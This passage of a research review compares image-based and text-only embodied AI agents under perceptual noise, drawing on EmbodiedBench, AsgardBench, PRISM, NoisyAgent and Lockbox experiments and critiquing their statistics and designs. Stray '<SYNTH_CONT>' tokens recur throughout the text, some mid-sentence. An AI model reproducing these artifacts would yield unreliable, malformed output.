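EMMA trained on many ALFWorld episodes, while Reflexion worked from a prompt. Training on a task can make an agent less dependent on what it perceives, because the agent learns where apples usually are and what usually comes next. Liu and colleagues' blind agent completed some tasks using such habits alone. Running EMMA with blank images would show how much of its success under noise came from habit, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

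The agents also differ in memory. EMMA chooses from the current image, so a bad crop directly affects only one decision, though the consequences of that decision remain. Agents like Reflexion usually keep the whole history of an attempt in the prompt, including any corrupted sentences. A later sentence may correct an earlier one, but a reflection written from a garbled transcript may contain false advice for the next attempt. Reflexion also benefits from retrying tasks, and Yang and colleagues don't say how many attempts it made to reach its scores, with or without noise.

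The two agents probably use different language models as well. EMMA's has 7 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues don't name the one they used for Reflexion. It is also unclear whether they protected Reflexion's instruction from the noise. ALFWorld's opening text describes the room and ends with the task. If they corrupted this passage, Reflexion may sometimes have pursued the wrong goal, while EMMA always received its instruction intact.

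Yang and colleagues ran one other experiment in which both agents faced the same change in the same form. They replaced the template instructions with instructions written by people, which contained many verbs and objects that the templates lack. EMMA's success rate fell 14 points, from 82% to 68%, and Reflexion's fell 13 points, from 91% to 78%. EMMA therefore kept 83% of its original success rate and Reflexion kept 86%. The experiment tested unfamiliar wording rather than perceptual noise, so it doesn't show how camera noise affects either agent. It does show that the image-based agent was no more robust when both agents faced this same disturbance.

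### Corrupting one scene for both agents

A fairer test would change the scene once, before rendering it as an image or describing it in text, so that both agents receive the same error. For example, if a kettle hides the apple, the text must also leave the apple out, but ALFWorld's own descriptions may still include it.

One option is to render the altered scene as an image, give the image to the visual agent, and give the text-only agent a captioning model's description of it. Both agents then depend on the same pixels. If the captioning model uses EMMA's encoder, this design also tests Yang and colleagues' explanation, because a text-only agent whose input passes through the same filter should become more robust. However, a poor caption would lower the text-only agent's score even if the agent reasoned perfectly.

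The other option removes the captioning model. The experimenter edits the simulator's list of facts, such as by changing an apple to a pear, and produces both the image and the text from the edited list. The visual agent sees a pear and the text-only agent reads "pear 1", but the simulator still treats the object as an apple when it checks the goal. This design gives both agents the same false belief but, like any test with an inserted error, can't show how often a camera would cause that error.

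The same VLM should be tested with images and with text, using the same training, memory and number of attempts. Each noisy episode should be paired with a matching clean one. Runs without observations would show what each agent can do from learned behavior alone.

Experimenters who still want to use crops and token replacement can match how much task-relevant information each removes. They could ask a person or a separate model to list the relevant facts in each corrupted observation, such as which object is on the counter and whether the fridge is open, then adjust the crop and the token replacement rate until that reader recovers the same share of facts from both. Any remaining difference in task success would reflect how the agents use degraded information rather than how much they were given.

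### Text agents that train under noise

Reflexion's fragility would be weak evidence about text-only agents in general if training could remove it. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried such training on language-model agents that use software tools. Their tasks involve customer service, food delivery and travel booking rather than household robots, but the agents are text-only and act on observations that may be wrong.

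Their method, NoisyAgent, adds noise to the simulated user's messages and the tools' output. Users may be vague, change their minds or include irrelevant details. Tools may fail, return truncated or redundant output, or give false information. Yang and colleagues used arbitrary tokens as noise, but NoisyAgent uses a language model to generate it, so most of it is readable and some of it is plausible but false.

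NoisyAgent uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task 64 times and learns to favour what the more successful attempts did. At most half of the attempts contain noise. The score $\hat{A}$ that determines how strongly an attempt is reinforced comes from its reward $r$ and from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in its group:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

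The method calculates this score separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose half the attempts are noisy, 80% of clean attempts succeed, and 20% of noisy ones do. In a single pooled group, every success would score 1. With separate groups, a clean success scores 0.5 and a noisy success scores 2, so the agent learns more from the rare noisy successes than from the clean ones. Training starts without noise, and the method increases the noise whenever the clean and noisy success rates are less than 5 percentage points apart.

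The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, after training with NoisyAgent and after training without noise using GSPO, the algorithm NoisyAgent builds on.

| Domain | No noise in training: clean / noisy (%) | Retention (%) | NoisyAgent: clean / noisy (%) | Retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 46.5 / 31.8 | 68 | 47.6 / 36.4 | 76 |
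| Airline | 37.5 / 32.5 | 87 | 40.0 / 38.0 | 95 |
| Telecom | 39.0 / 34.4 | 88 | 40.8 / 38.4 | 94 |
| Delivery | 21.3 / 16.0 | 75 | 22.3 / 21.5 | 97 |
| In-store services | 23.0 / 15.0 | 65 | 24.0 / 16.3 | 68 |
| Travel | 4.5 / 2.8 | 61 | 5.0 / 4.8 | 95 |

Retention rose in every domain, but it barely changed for in-store services, and the travel scores are too low for the increase there to mean much. After training, noise still lowered the agent's retail score by 11 points. Clean scores also rose by only 0.5 to 3 points, but they did so in all twelve comparisons across this model and a larger one with 32 billion parameters.

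The benefit of training with noise depends on how the noise is added. In the delivery domain, agents trained with noise on every attempt succeeded 13.3% of the time when tested with noise and 14.8% without it. Agents trained with no noise did better on both tests, at 16.0% and 21.3%. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts, with the noise at a fixed difficulty, gave 20.0% and 21.5%, close to the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from mixing in clean attempts, with a smaller contribution from gradually increasing the difficulty of the noise.

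The agents seem to have coped with noise partly by repeating tool calls. In the retail domain, before training with NoisyAgent, the model made 7.1 tool calls per episode under clean conditions and 13.9 under noise. After training, it made 6.7 and 11.4. Repeating a call helps when a tool fails at random, but not when the errors are systematic.

These results show that a text-only agent's sensitivity to noise depends partly on its training. They don't show that training would protect Reflexion from random token replacement, which differs from the noise in the NoisyAgent experiments. The test also somewhat favours NoisyAgent. It uses AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers helped create, and which divides noise into user errors and tool errors, as the training does. A text-only agent trained on corrupted ALFWorld descriptions would be a better comparison for EMMA, which was trained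 on clean images.

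## EmbodiedBench and AsgardBench: what happens when the images are removed

EmbodiedBench and AsgardBench, two later benchmarks for VLM agents, include the test without images that was missing for EMMA. Its result matters for any study of visual noise, because corrupting the images can't show much if an agent does just as well without them.

*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its agent, which moves through simulated homes and answers questions about them, scored 45.5% without reaching any of its targets, and a blind control scored 45.4%. Blurring the agent's images would probably leave its score near 45%, which would make it look very robust.

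A noisy score is therefore easier to interpret beside a blind score, which is the success rate of the same agent with no images. The three scores together give the share of the benefit of vision that survives the noise:

$$\text{visual benefit kept} = \frac{SR_{\text{noisy}} - SR_{\text{blind}}}{SR_{\text{clean}} - SR_{\text{blind}}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 58% of episodes with clean images, 37.5% with noisy ones and 17% with none. With noisy images, it keeps 65% of its clean success rate but only half of the 41-point benefit it got from clean images. If the clean and blind scores are equal, the second fraction has a denominator of zero, because images gave no benefit for noise to reduce. That fraction can also be negative, because a misleading image can make the agent do worse than it would with no image.

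### High-level and low-level tasks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, tested 19 VLMs on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. (This is not the Yang of the EMMA paper.) Two of the environments use high-level actions, each of which stands for a series of movements. In EB-ALFRED, which has household tasks like ALFWorld's, "find an apple" takes the agent to the apple. In EB-Habitat, the agent can go directly only to furniture and other places that hold things, so it may have to visit several of them to find the apple.

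The other two environments use low-level actions, which a robot can carry out directly. In EB-Navigation, the agent walks to a named object in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 90 degrees. In EB-Manipulation, it moves a robot arm by writing seven numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it is open.

For the language-only condition, Yang and colleagues removed the images from two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models still had the instruction, the permitted actions, some worked examples and a history of their actions with the simulator's feedback. The printed prompts contain no description of the room to replace the image. These agents therefore knew less than a text-only agent in ALFWorld, which reads what is on each countertop, and "blind" describes them better. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

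| Environment | GPT-4o: images | GPT-4o: blind | Retention | GPT-4o-mini: images | GPT-4o-mini: blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 103 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 95 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 30 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 56 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat have 300 tasks each, so GPT-4o's scores there have a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, and its differences of 1.7 and 3 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 7 points in EB-ALFRED without images is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the images may have distracted the smaller model. GPT-4o's loss of 40 points in navigation is too large to be chance.

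Yang and colleagues conclude that low-level tasks depend on vision much more than high-level ones. The scores are consistent with this, but the two kinds of task also differ in how much information the text provides.

### How a blind agent completes a household task

A blind agent in EB-ALFRED doesn't need to know where the apple is, because "find an apple" works whenever there is an apple in the scene. If a later action fails, the simulator gives a possible reason, for example that the agent is already holding something. The worked examples also show the usual steps for each type of task, such as finding the object, picking it up, washing it and putting it in the fridge.

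On the 50 basic tasks in EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 62%, a difference of one task, when Yang and colleagues removed the images. It fell by 10 points when they kept the images but removed the feedback, and to around 40% when they kept both but removed the worked examples. They did not remove the images and feedback together, which would have shown how much the agent relied on feedback when it had no images.

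GPT-4o scored higher without images on tasks that identify objects by their appearance, at 52% against 46% in EB-ALFRED and 74% against 68% in EB-Habitat, although these tasks should have been the hardest for an agent that can't see. One EB-Habitat instruction describes a small red object with a green top and a large gray piece of furniture with a backrest. The list of permitted actions includes picking up a strawberry and going to a sofa, so a language model can probably guess both objects.

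Images seem to have helped with high-level actions in one case that the averages don't show. On the long tasks in EB-Habitat, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 36% without them. This may be because an agent with images can see that a wrench isn't on the table, while an agent without them has to try to pick it up and fail, which uses up one of the 30 actions allowed per task. That explanation is only a guess, since there were only 50 long tasks and GPT-4o-mini scored 14% with or without images.

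The text in EB-Navigation gives the agent much less information. Yang and colleagues limited the feedback to whether each action was valid, because a real robot could obtain that much. When the target was out of sight at the start, GPT-4o succeeded in 55% of tasks with images and in none without them. When the target was in view at the start, it sometimes succeeded without images, perhaps because walking forward was sometimes enough.

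EB-Manipulation gives the agent the coordinates of each object as text. Without images, the agent still has each object's position but can't tell which is the star and which is the cube. It can guess and sometimes be right. GPT-4o's score of 16.2% without images therefore owes a good deal to the coordinates supplied by the simulator, and the 13 points it lost probably understate how much vision matters to an agent that has to locate objects itself.

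### Errors of perception, and image size

Yang and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's failures by cause, using ten failed episodes from each group of tasks. In EB-ALFRED, they attributed 4% of the errors to perception, 41% to reasoning and 55% to planning. In EB-Manipulation, they attributed 33% to perception, mostly from misidentifying objects, even though the images had boxes drawn around the objects.

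These percentages are shares of failures, and the two environments have different failure rates. GPT-4o failed 44% of tasks in EB-ALFRED and 71% in EB-Manipulation. If the sample was representative, perception errors would account for failure in about 2% of all EB-ALFRED tasks (4% of the 44%) and about 23% of all EB-Manipulation tasks. Perfect vision could have raised the success rates by the same number of percentage points if the agent made no further mistakes.

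The 4% figure is consistent with the blind scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o saw the rooms accurately, since harmless misperceptions don't appear in a count of failures. The categories also overlap. If the agent overlooks a closed cabinet door and tries to put a mug inside, a reviewer might record an invalid action, which counts as a planning error. *ESCA* (2025) reports a separate manual check on 60 EB-ALFRED tasks in which GPT-4o did make perception errors, and giving it a scene graph (a structured list of the objects in view and their relationships) reduced them.

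The closest thing to a noise test in EmbodiedBench is a comparison of image sizes, because a smaller image loses fine detail. Yang and colleagues tried images 300, 500 and 700 pixels square with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 500-pixel images gave the best results in navigation and manipulation. In EB-ALFRED, larger images raised success by 2 to 4 points.

EmbodiedBench suggests that small images lack necessary detail, while large ones add complexity that makes it harder for a model to focus. Adding a second camera view also lowered success in navigation and manipulation, which suggests that these models handled extra visual information poorly. However, the manipulation test used only 48 tasks, so a single task changed the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and neither experiment shows what went wrong inside the models. The best image size may also differ for newer models, which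 process images differently.

### AsgardBench: one instruction, several correct plans

EmbodiedBench's high-level results have two possible explanations. The tasks may not have required vision, or GPT-4o may have been unable to use what it saw. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft Research, uses household tasks that make the first explanation much less likely.

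AsgardBench has 108 tasks of 12 types, set in kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms in the same THOR simulator. The actions are high-level, and a "find" command brings any object into view, so the agent never has to navigate. The tasks are difficult because the state of the objects varies. When the instruction is to cook an egg in a pan and serve it on a plate, the pan and the plate may each be clean or dirty. The agent must wash a dirty dish before putting food in it, so the same instruction has four possible starting states, each of which requires a different sequence of actions. The sink may also contain food or cutlery, which stops the tap from turning on.

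The prompt lists the names of the objects in the scene and the rules of the simulated world, but not which dishes are dirty, so the agent can't work out every step in advance from the text. At each turn, the model writes a complete plan for the rest of the task, and the simulator carries out only the first action. The model then receives images from before and after the action and can revise the plan. For example, if it planned to put a mug straight into the coffee machine and the image shows that the mug is dirty, it has to add steps to wash it. If the next image shows a potato in the sink, it also has to add steps to remove the potato.

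A blind agent could wash every dish as a precaution, but each wash takes several actions. The simulator stops an agent that has used 1.5 times as many steps as a known solution, though one that is still making progress may continue until it has used twice as many steps as that solution. It also ends the episode after ten impossible actions in a row.

Tupini and colleagues varied the feedback as well as the images. With no feedback, the agent sees only a list of its past actions. Simple feedback, the standard setting, marks each action as a success or a failure. Detailed feedback also gives a reason for each failure, such as "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean."

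The table gives median success rates in per cent. A dash marks a condition that Tupini and colleagues did not run, citing cost.

| Model | Images: none | Images: simple | Images: detailed | Blind: none | Blind: simple | Blind: detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
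| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

With simple feedback, seven of the nine models did more than twice as well with images as without. The other two rarely succeeded in either condition, so their near-perfect retention is uninformative.

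GPT-4o is the most useful case because it appears in both benchmarks. Without images, it kept all of its success in EB-ALFRED but only 18% of it in AsgardBench, although both use high-level actions in the same simulator. The prompts and tasks differ in many ways, but GPT-4o was evidently able to use images when a household task required them. The comparison also suggests that the level of the actions is not the main reason vision matters in some tasks and not in others. AsgardBench has no low-level actions, yet removing the images did more harm there than in EB-Navigation. Vision seems to matter when the agent can neither get the same information some other way nor do without it.

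Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39 of AsgardBench's 108 tasks (36.1%) without images, so the benchmark does not remove every shortcut. Some of these tasks, such as turning on the television, require little visual information, and a strong model may infer a good deal from which actions fail. A noise test on AsgardBench could still be informative for this model, because its score is 40 points higher with clean images.

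The benchmark's images are about as easy to read as the simulator allows. Tupini and colleagues removed pepper shakers because they looked like salt shakers, moved slices apart so that sliced food was recognisable, and added a translucent hand to show when the agent was holding something. The models still made visual mistakes. GPT-4o mistook reflections on a stove for flames from a burning pan, and GPT-5.2 mistook something green in its hand for part of a stool. After a mistake like this, an agent often repeated an impossible action.

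### Error messages as a substitute for sight

Detailed feedback raised the blind scores of all six models tested with it. Suppose a blind agent tries to put toast on a dirty plate. With no feedback, it can't tell that the action failed. With simple feedback, it knows that the action failed, but not whether the plate was dirty, the plate was out of view, or the agent wasn't holding the toast. With a detailed message, it learns the cause and can plan to wash the plate. It has used a step to learn what it could have seen in an image.

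Three models scored higher with detailed feedback and no images than in the standard setting, which provides images and simple feedback. Qwen3-VL scored 38.3% without images and 32.4% with them, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16.9% and 7.4%, and Llama-4 Maverick scored 9.5% and 5.8%.

That comparison changes both the images and the feedback. With detailed feedback in both conditions, Qwen3-VL scored 35.2% with images and 38.3% without, a difference of about three tasks, so images gave it no measurable benefit. With no feedback, images raised its score from 8.3% to 26.9%. A researcher who blurred Qwen3-VL's images would probably find the model robust with detailed feedback but might find it fragile without feedback.

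Kimi-K2.5, the strongest model tested in every condition, was an exception. It scored 14.2% with neither images nor feedback. Detailed messages alone added 27 points, and images alone added 41. With both, it scored 66.4%, 25 points higher than with the messages alone. GPT-4o and GLM-4.6V also did far better with images, by 33 and 22 points. Tupini and colleagues suggest that vision gives such models information that corrective messages can't. One plausible reason is that a message arrives only after a mistake and covers only that mistake, while an image can show in advance that the plate is dirty and the sink is full.

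Tupini and colleagues also write that detailed feedback improved performance for all models, but Kimi-K2.5's score with images fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. That is a difference of only two or three tasks, and they found that results varied between runs even with identical settings, so the feedback probably made little difference to a model that could already see the problem. They did not test Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 with detailed feedback, so it is unknown whether the same is true of those models. Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement warns that such feedback can mask weak perception, which fits Qwen3-VL better than Kimi-K2.5.

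Models also depend on text feedback in other visual tasks. *VisGym* (2026) removed this feedback from two mazes, a sliding-block puzzle, and a matchstick puzzle. Every model's average score fell when it had to tell from the images alone whether it had hit a wall or made an illegal move.

### Do newer models need the images?

There appears to be no published language-only EmbodiedBench score for a model from 2026, so it isn't known whether the pattern in the benchmark's high-level tasks still holds. Researchers still use the benchmark, but mostly to compare agents that all have images. *BrainMem* (2026), a study of agent memory, still tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reports a score of 62.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on EB-ALFRED, and 75.3% apparently with the memory system added. Without a run that removes the images, it isn't possible to tell how much of that gain came from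 better use of them.

*HODAgent* (2026) reports a pattern that resembles the original one. Its redesigned agent gained 9 points in EB-Navigation but less than 2 in EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. This is weak evidence because the redesign changed more than vision. *EmbodiSkill* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.2, and describes EB-Habitat as a test of visual object interaction. But GPT-4o kept 95% of its success there with the images removed, so that description needs support from a new run without images.

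Results are clearer on newer benchmarks with tasks designed to require vision. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026) replaced all the images in its benchmark, SCOPER-bench, with black ones. The model Embodied-R1.5 then completed 5.5% of tasks in one simulated environment and 2.7% in the other. The paper treats near-zero scores like these as proof that its tasks require vision. They are weaker evidence when a model also scores poorly with images. In the second environment, RoboBrain2.5-8B completed only 5.8% of tasks with images, while Qwen3.8-27B completed 21.1%, so Qwen's score had more room to fall.

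*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests some of the strongest recent models, but they answer questions about plans and don't act. When videos, still images and information derived from them were removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 37.0 to 20.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 38.2 to 19.4. On the multiple-choice questions, models without this input scored about 22% to 26%, while guessing would give 25%.

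These results are consistent with AsgardBench's finding that stronger models use images when the text doesn't contain the answer. They can't show whether the same models would still do as well without images in EB-ALFRED. A stronger model could use the images more, but it could also be better at guessing what they contain.

### What the comparisons imply for text-only agents

In EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o matched its performance with images when it worked without them because the tasks followed familiar routines, the "find" action located the objects, and error messages helped it correct some of its mistakes. It had almost no information about the kitchen, so the result does not show that text gives agents a more accurate picture of their surroundings or makes them more reliable.

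Those messages come from the simulator's true state, so they contain no perceptual errors. AsgardBench's prompt includes an instruction to treat the success and failure signals as ground truth. A robot in a real kitchen might detect that its gripper had closed on nothing, but to report that the plate is dirty, it would need a camera and a recogniser, and both can be wrong. An agent that relies on such reports is therefore protected from perceptual noise only in the simulator.

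The blind scores in AsgardBench don't show that text-only agents are unreliable either. Microsoft's announcement refers to "text-only descriptions of the scene", but the prompt that Tupini and colleagues print describes the scene only with a list of object names. A text-only agent given a fuller description would also read that the plate is dirty and the sink contains a potato. Neither benchmark includes a run with such a description. If Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% with one, most of its failures with images would probably be due to perception, and if it scored 77%, hardly any would be.

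## PRISM and the Lockbox: errors added to a planner's description of the scene

Unlike EmbodiedBench and AsgardBench, PRISM includes a baseline run with a correct description of the scene. Lim and colleagues gave a language model an oracle list of the objects in view, then deleted entries at random or had a VLM write the list instead. The planner stayed the same, so any change in success should come from the list. The Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle for robots, allows a similar test, in which false reports seemed to help.

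### How PRISM's agent uses its object list

PRISM has 300 tasks in five simulated apartments. Basic tasks name their objects. In reasoning tasks, the agent has to infer what to find from a hint, such as a bed from "I'm tired". Long-horizon tasks involve at least three objects. The agent has 60 steps for each task.

At each step, the perception module lists the objects in view. A memory module reads this list, the recent actions and an inventory of every room, then writes a summary of progress and suggests which room to go to next. A planning module picks one of 21 actions. To act on an object, it must copy the object's identifier from the current list, so if the list omits the fridge, the agent can't open the fridge even when standing in front of it.

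The memory and planning modules never receive the image. To add random noise, Lim and colleagues deleted 20% or 40% of the visible objects from the list. In another condition, a VLM listed the types of object it detected in the image, and the simulator supplied the identifiers of all visible objects of those types.

The identifiers and the room inventory stayed correct, so an agent that overlooked the fridge could still read that the kitchen had one. The VLM apparently couldn't add false objects, because an object type that isn't in view has no identifiers to supply. The test therefore covers missed objects but not invented ones, and Lim and colleagues describe the VLM result as a conservative estimate of the damage real perception would do.

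### What the missing objects cost

The planner and the memory module both used GPT-5.2. In another test in the table, Lim and colleagues deleted information from the agent's memory instead of its current view.

| Condition | Success (%) | Steps | Tokens (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle list | 74.0 | 26.6 | 113.1 |
| 20% of visible objects missing | 72.0 | 26.6 | 108.2 |
| 40% of visible objects missing | 64.0 | 31.0 | 126.6 |
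| List written by a VLM | 62.0 | 34.0 | 211.8 |
| 20% missing from memory | 72.0 | 28.3 | 117.9 |
| 40% missing from memory | 68.0 | 29.5 | 117.5 |

The agent's success rate fell only slightly when 20% of objects were missing, which Lim and colleagues attribute to its ability to move closer and look again. They report that the losses when 40% were missing were mainly on long-horizon tasks, but they don't give success rates by task type. Small error rates should compound most in long-horizon tasks.

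Even with a perfect list, the agent failed 26% of runs, while people failed 8% of the same tasks, so perception was not its only weakness. When Lim and colleagues removed the summary of progress, success fell to 38%. When they replaced the summary with the raw history of actions, success was 62%. Success was also 62% with the VLM's list, which missed two objects in five, so removing the summary hurt the agent more than missing those objects did.

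The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Lim and colleagues say they used 45 tasks, 15 of each type. With 45 runs, a success rate can be 73.3% or 75.6% but not 74.0%. All the rates in these tests are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 runs. In that case, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with the oracle list, 36 with 20% of objects missing, 32 with 40% missing and 31 with the VLM.

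The 95% Wilson intervals are then about 60% to 84% for the oracle list and 50% to 76% with 40% of objects missing. The 10-point difference is well within sampling error if the runs are independent. Pairing the runs by task would make the test more sensitive, but the difference would still miss the usual 5% threshold. Even if five runs went from success to failure and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The fall with the VLM's list would meet the threshold only if exactly six runs changed, all from success to failure, and Lim and colleagues don't report how individual runs changed.

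### Random and systematic misses

Lim and colleagues conclude that the VLM's errors did more harm than random deletion because they were systematic. The VLM tended to miss objects that the task depended on, such as the fridge when the agent had to fill a container. This is plausible, but the agent succeeded in only one fewer run with the VLM than with 40% random deletion. They also don't report how many objects the VLM missed. If it had missed 45% of them at random, the agent would probably have done about as badly.

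Permanent recognition failures can reduce an agent's success much more than independent misses at the same average rate. Suppose a task needs three objects, and the agent gets three looks at each but has to recognise it only once. If every look has an independent 20% chance of missing the object, the agent finds all three objects 98% of the time. If the recogniser instead always fails on 20% of objects and always recognises the rest, the agent finds all three only 51% of the time. At a miss rate of 40%, the figures are 82% for independent misses and 22% for permanent failures.

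Under the same assumptions, a VLM that permanently overlooked 6% of objects would lower success from 74% to 62%. The measured score is therefore consistent with a VLM that always misses the same few objects or one that misses nearly half of all objects at random. To tell these apart, a researcher could record the VLM's misses and replay them in shuffled order, so that the agent misses equally many objects but not the same ones every time. If success recovered, repeatedly missing the same objects would explain the drop.

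The token count also nearly doubled with the VLM. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the planner reasoning at greater length as it tries to recover. But randomly deleting 40% of objects left the tokens per step almost unchanged, at about 4,000, while the VLM raised them to about 6,000. Lim and colleagues don't say whether the count includes the VLM's own tokens, which may account for some of the increase.

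### Errors that stay in the history

An agent's memory can make a random error persist. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) tested this with simulated cooking tasks that describe the kitchen in text. They added items to the description or removed them, either every ten steps or every five.

| Agent | No noise (%) | Every 10 steps (%) | Every 5 steps (%) |
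| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 74 | 67 | 62 |
| ReCAP | 71 | 66 | 62 |
| GiG | 93 | 94 | 93 |

ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and ReCAP keeps a tree of subgoals. Both keep old observations in the prompt, so one sentence wrongly reporting that a tomato is missing can mislead the agent long after the tomato has reappeared. GiG, which Li and colleagues designed, keeps a scene graph and updates it with each observation, so a later, correct observation overwrites the error.

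This explanation fits the scores, but in these cooking tasks GiG also received a forecast of what each permitted action would do, derived from the simulator's rules. Li and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the forecasts from the true state or from the corrupted description. If they used the true state, GiG had a clean source of information that the other agents lacked. Running GiG without the forecasts, or giving them to ReAct, would show how much of GiG's advantage came from them. The benchmark has 100 starting situations, so ReAct's 12-point fall is about as large as its margin of error, although both older agents' scores fell at each level of noise.

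Correct observations don't help an agent that fails to act on them. *Robotouille* (2025), which introduced these cooking tasks, changed the kitchen itself instead of the description. Once per run, food that the agent had cut had a 33% chance of becoming whole again. GPT-4o still received a true description of the food, but its success rate fell in every group of cutting tasks, in one case from 80% to 10%. The runs that succeeded were mostly those in which the food became whole immediately, while the agent was still cutting.

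### A puzzle that o1 solved faster from images

The Lockbox is a wooden panel with two sliding bars and two rotating parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The aim is to move the leftmost rotating part. The solver has to learn by trial which parts block which others.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had OpenAI's o1 solve the puzzle through a robot arm. At each step, o1 chose a part, the arm tried to move it, and o1 received a new observation, which was a colour image, a colour image with depth, or a text description of each part's true position. The instructions were otherwise the same. They ran ten trials of up to 20 steps with each kind of input.

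The model solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each of the three inputs. It reached that total after 11 steps with colour images and after 15 with the true positions. A hand-written strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded in every trial, and solved 80% of trials within 9 steps.

Only eight trials succeeded in each condition, so the step at which success reached 80% is the length of the slowest successful trial. The gap between 11 and 15 steps is therefore the difference between two single trials. Zenkri and Brock report that colour images were faster at most success levels, with depth images usually in between, which gives the result some support. Ten trials per input are still too few to establish the order of the inputs.

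Zenkri and Brock also counted how often o1 misjudged what its last action had done. It was wrong in 22% of steps with colour images, 27% with depth and 5% with the true positions given as text. The errors with text can't come from vision, and they suggest that the model hallucinated changes that contradicted what it had read.

The researchers hypothesised from these rates that misreadings had helped o1. Another possible explanation is that the images show something about the mechanism that the text leaves out. Neither explanation fits the results with depth images well. These images contain everything in the colour images and caused the most misreadings, yet o1 was slower with them than with colour alone.

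### False reports in a simulated Lockbox

To test the hypothesis without images, Zenkri and Brock built a simulated Lockbox and described its state in text to GPT-4o. The simulator inverted the reported outcome of the model's action with a set probability. For example, it might report that a bar hadn't moved when it had. These false reports didn't change the bar's actual position. Zenkri and Brock ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities from 0% to 60%.

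GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials without noise, or 7 of 30. Success peaked when 40% of the reports were false, at about 2.85 times that rate, which corresponds to 20 of 30. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 12% to 41% without noise and 49% to 81% at the peak. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for picking the best of six noise levels. It is much less certain that success peaks at 40% noise rather than at a different level.

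GPT-4o did best when the reports carried almost no information, which suggests that it used accurate reports badly. If both outcomes are equally likely, a report that is always right carries one bit of information about what happened, one that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits, and one that is wrong half the time carries none. An agent that picked parts at random would be a useful comparison. If it also solved about two thirds of the puzzles, the noise would only have replaced GPT-4o's strategy with guessing.

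### Do broken action loops explain the gain?

Zenkri and Brock propose that noise helped by breaking action loops. When a part doesn't move, an accurate report describes the same state as before, so the model may repeat its action. AsgardBench's agents repeated impossible actions in much the same way. A false report changes the model's input and may lead to a different action.

A loop here is a sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. Without noise, about 80% of trials contained a loop, and this share fell by about 26% at 40% noise. Loops and success were negatively correlated ($r = -0.69$).

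The fall in loops is too small to explain the whole gain in success. The share of trials with loops fell by 21 or 26 percentage points, depending on whether the 26% figure is relative or absolute. Even if every trial without a loop succeeded and every trial with one failed, success would have risen by at most 26 points, but it rose by about 43. Noise must also have helped in trials that contained loops, perhaps by ending the loops sooner.

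The correlation may also be partly an effect of trial length. Trials end when the model solves the puzzle, so failed trials are longer and give the model more opportunities to repeat itself. To that extent, success would reduce loops, rather than loops preventing success. An agent that chose among the four parts at random would repeat some three-action sequence in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials and about a fifth of 10-step trials. Counting loops only in the first few actions of each trial would remove the effect of trial length.

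Zenkri and Brock treat the simulation as evidence for a possible mechanism, not as an explanation of what o1 did with the real puzzle. They used two older models from one company and a single layout. Newer models also loop, but some recover. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where models navigate between Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those.

### Blocking repetition without adding noise

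A more direct way to test the effect of loops is to prevent them while keeping the observations correct. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Going in Circles* with Jev, a fast model that scores the permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. Whenever Jev was about to take the same action in the same observed state for a third time, the program substituted Jev's next-best action.

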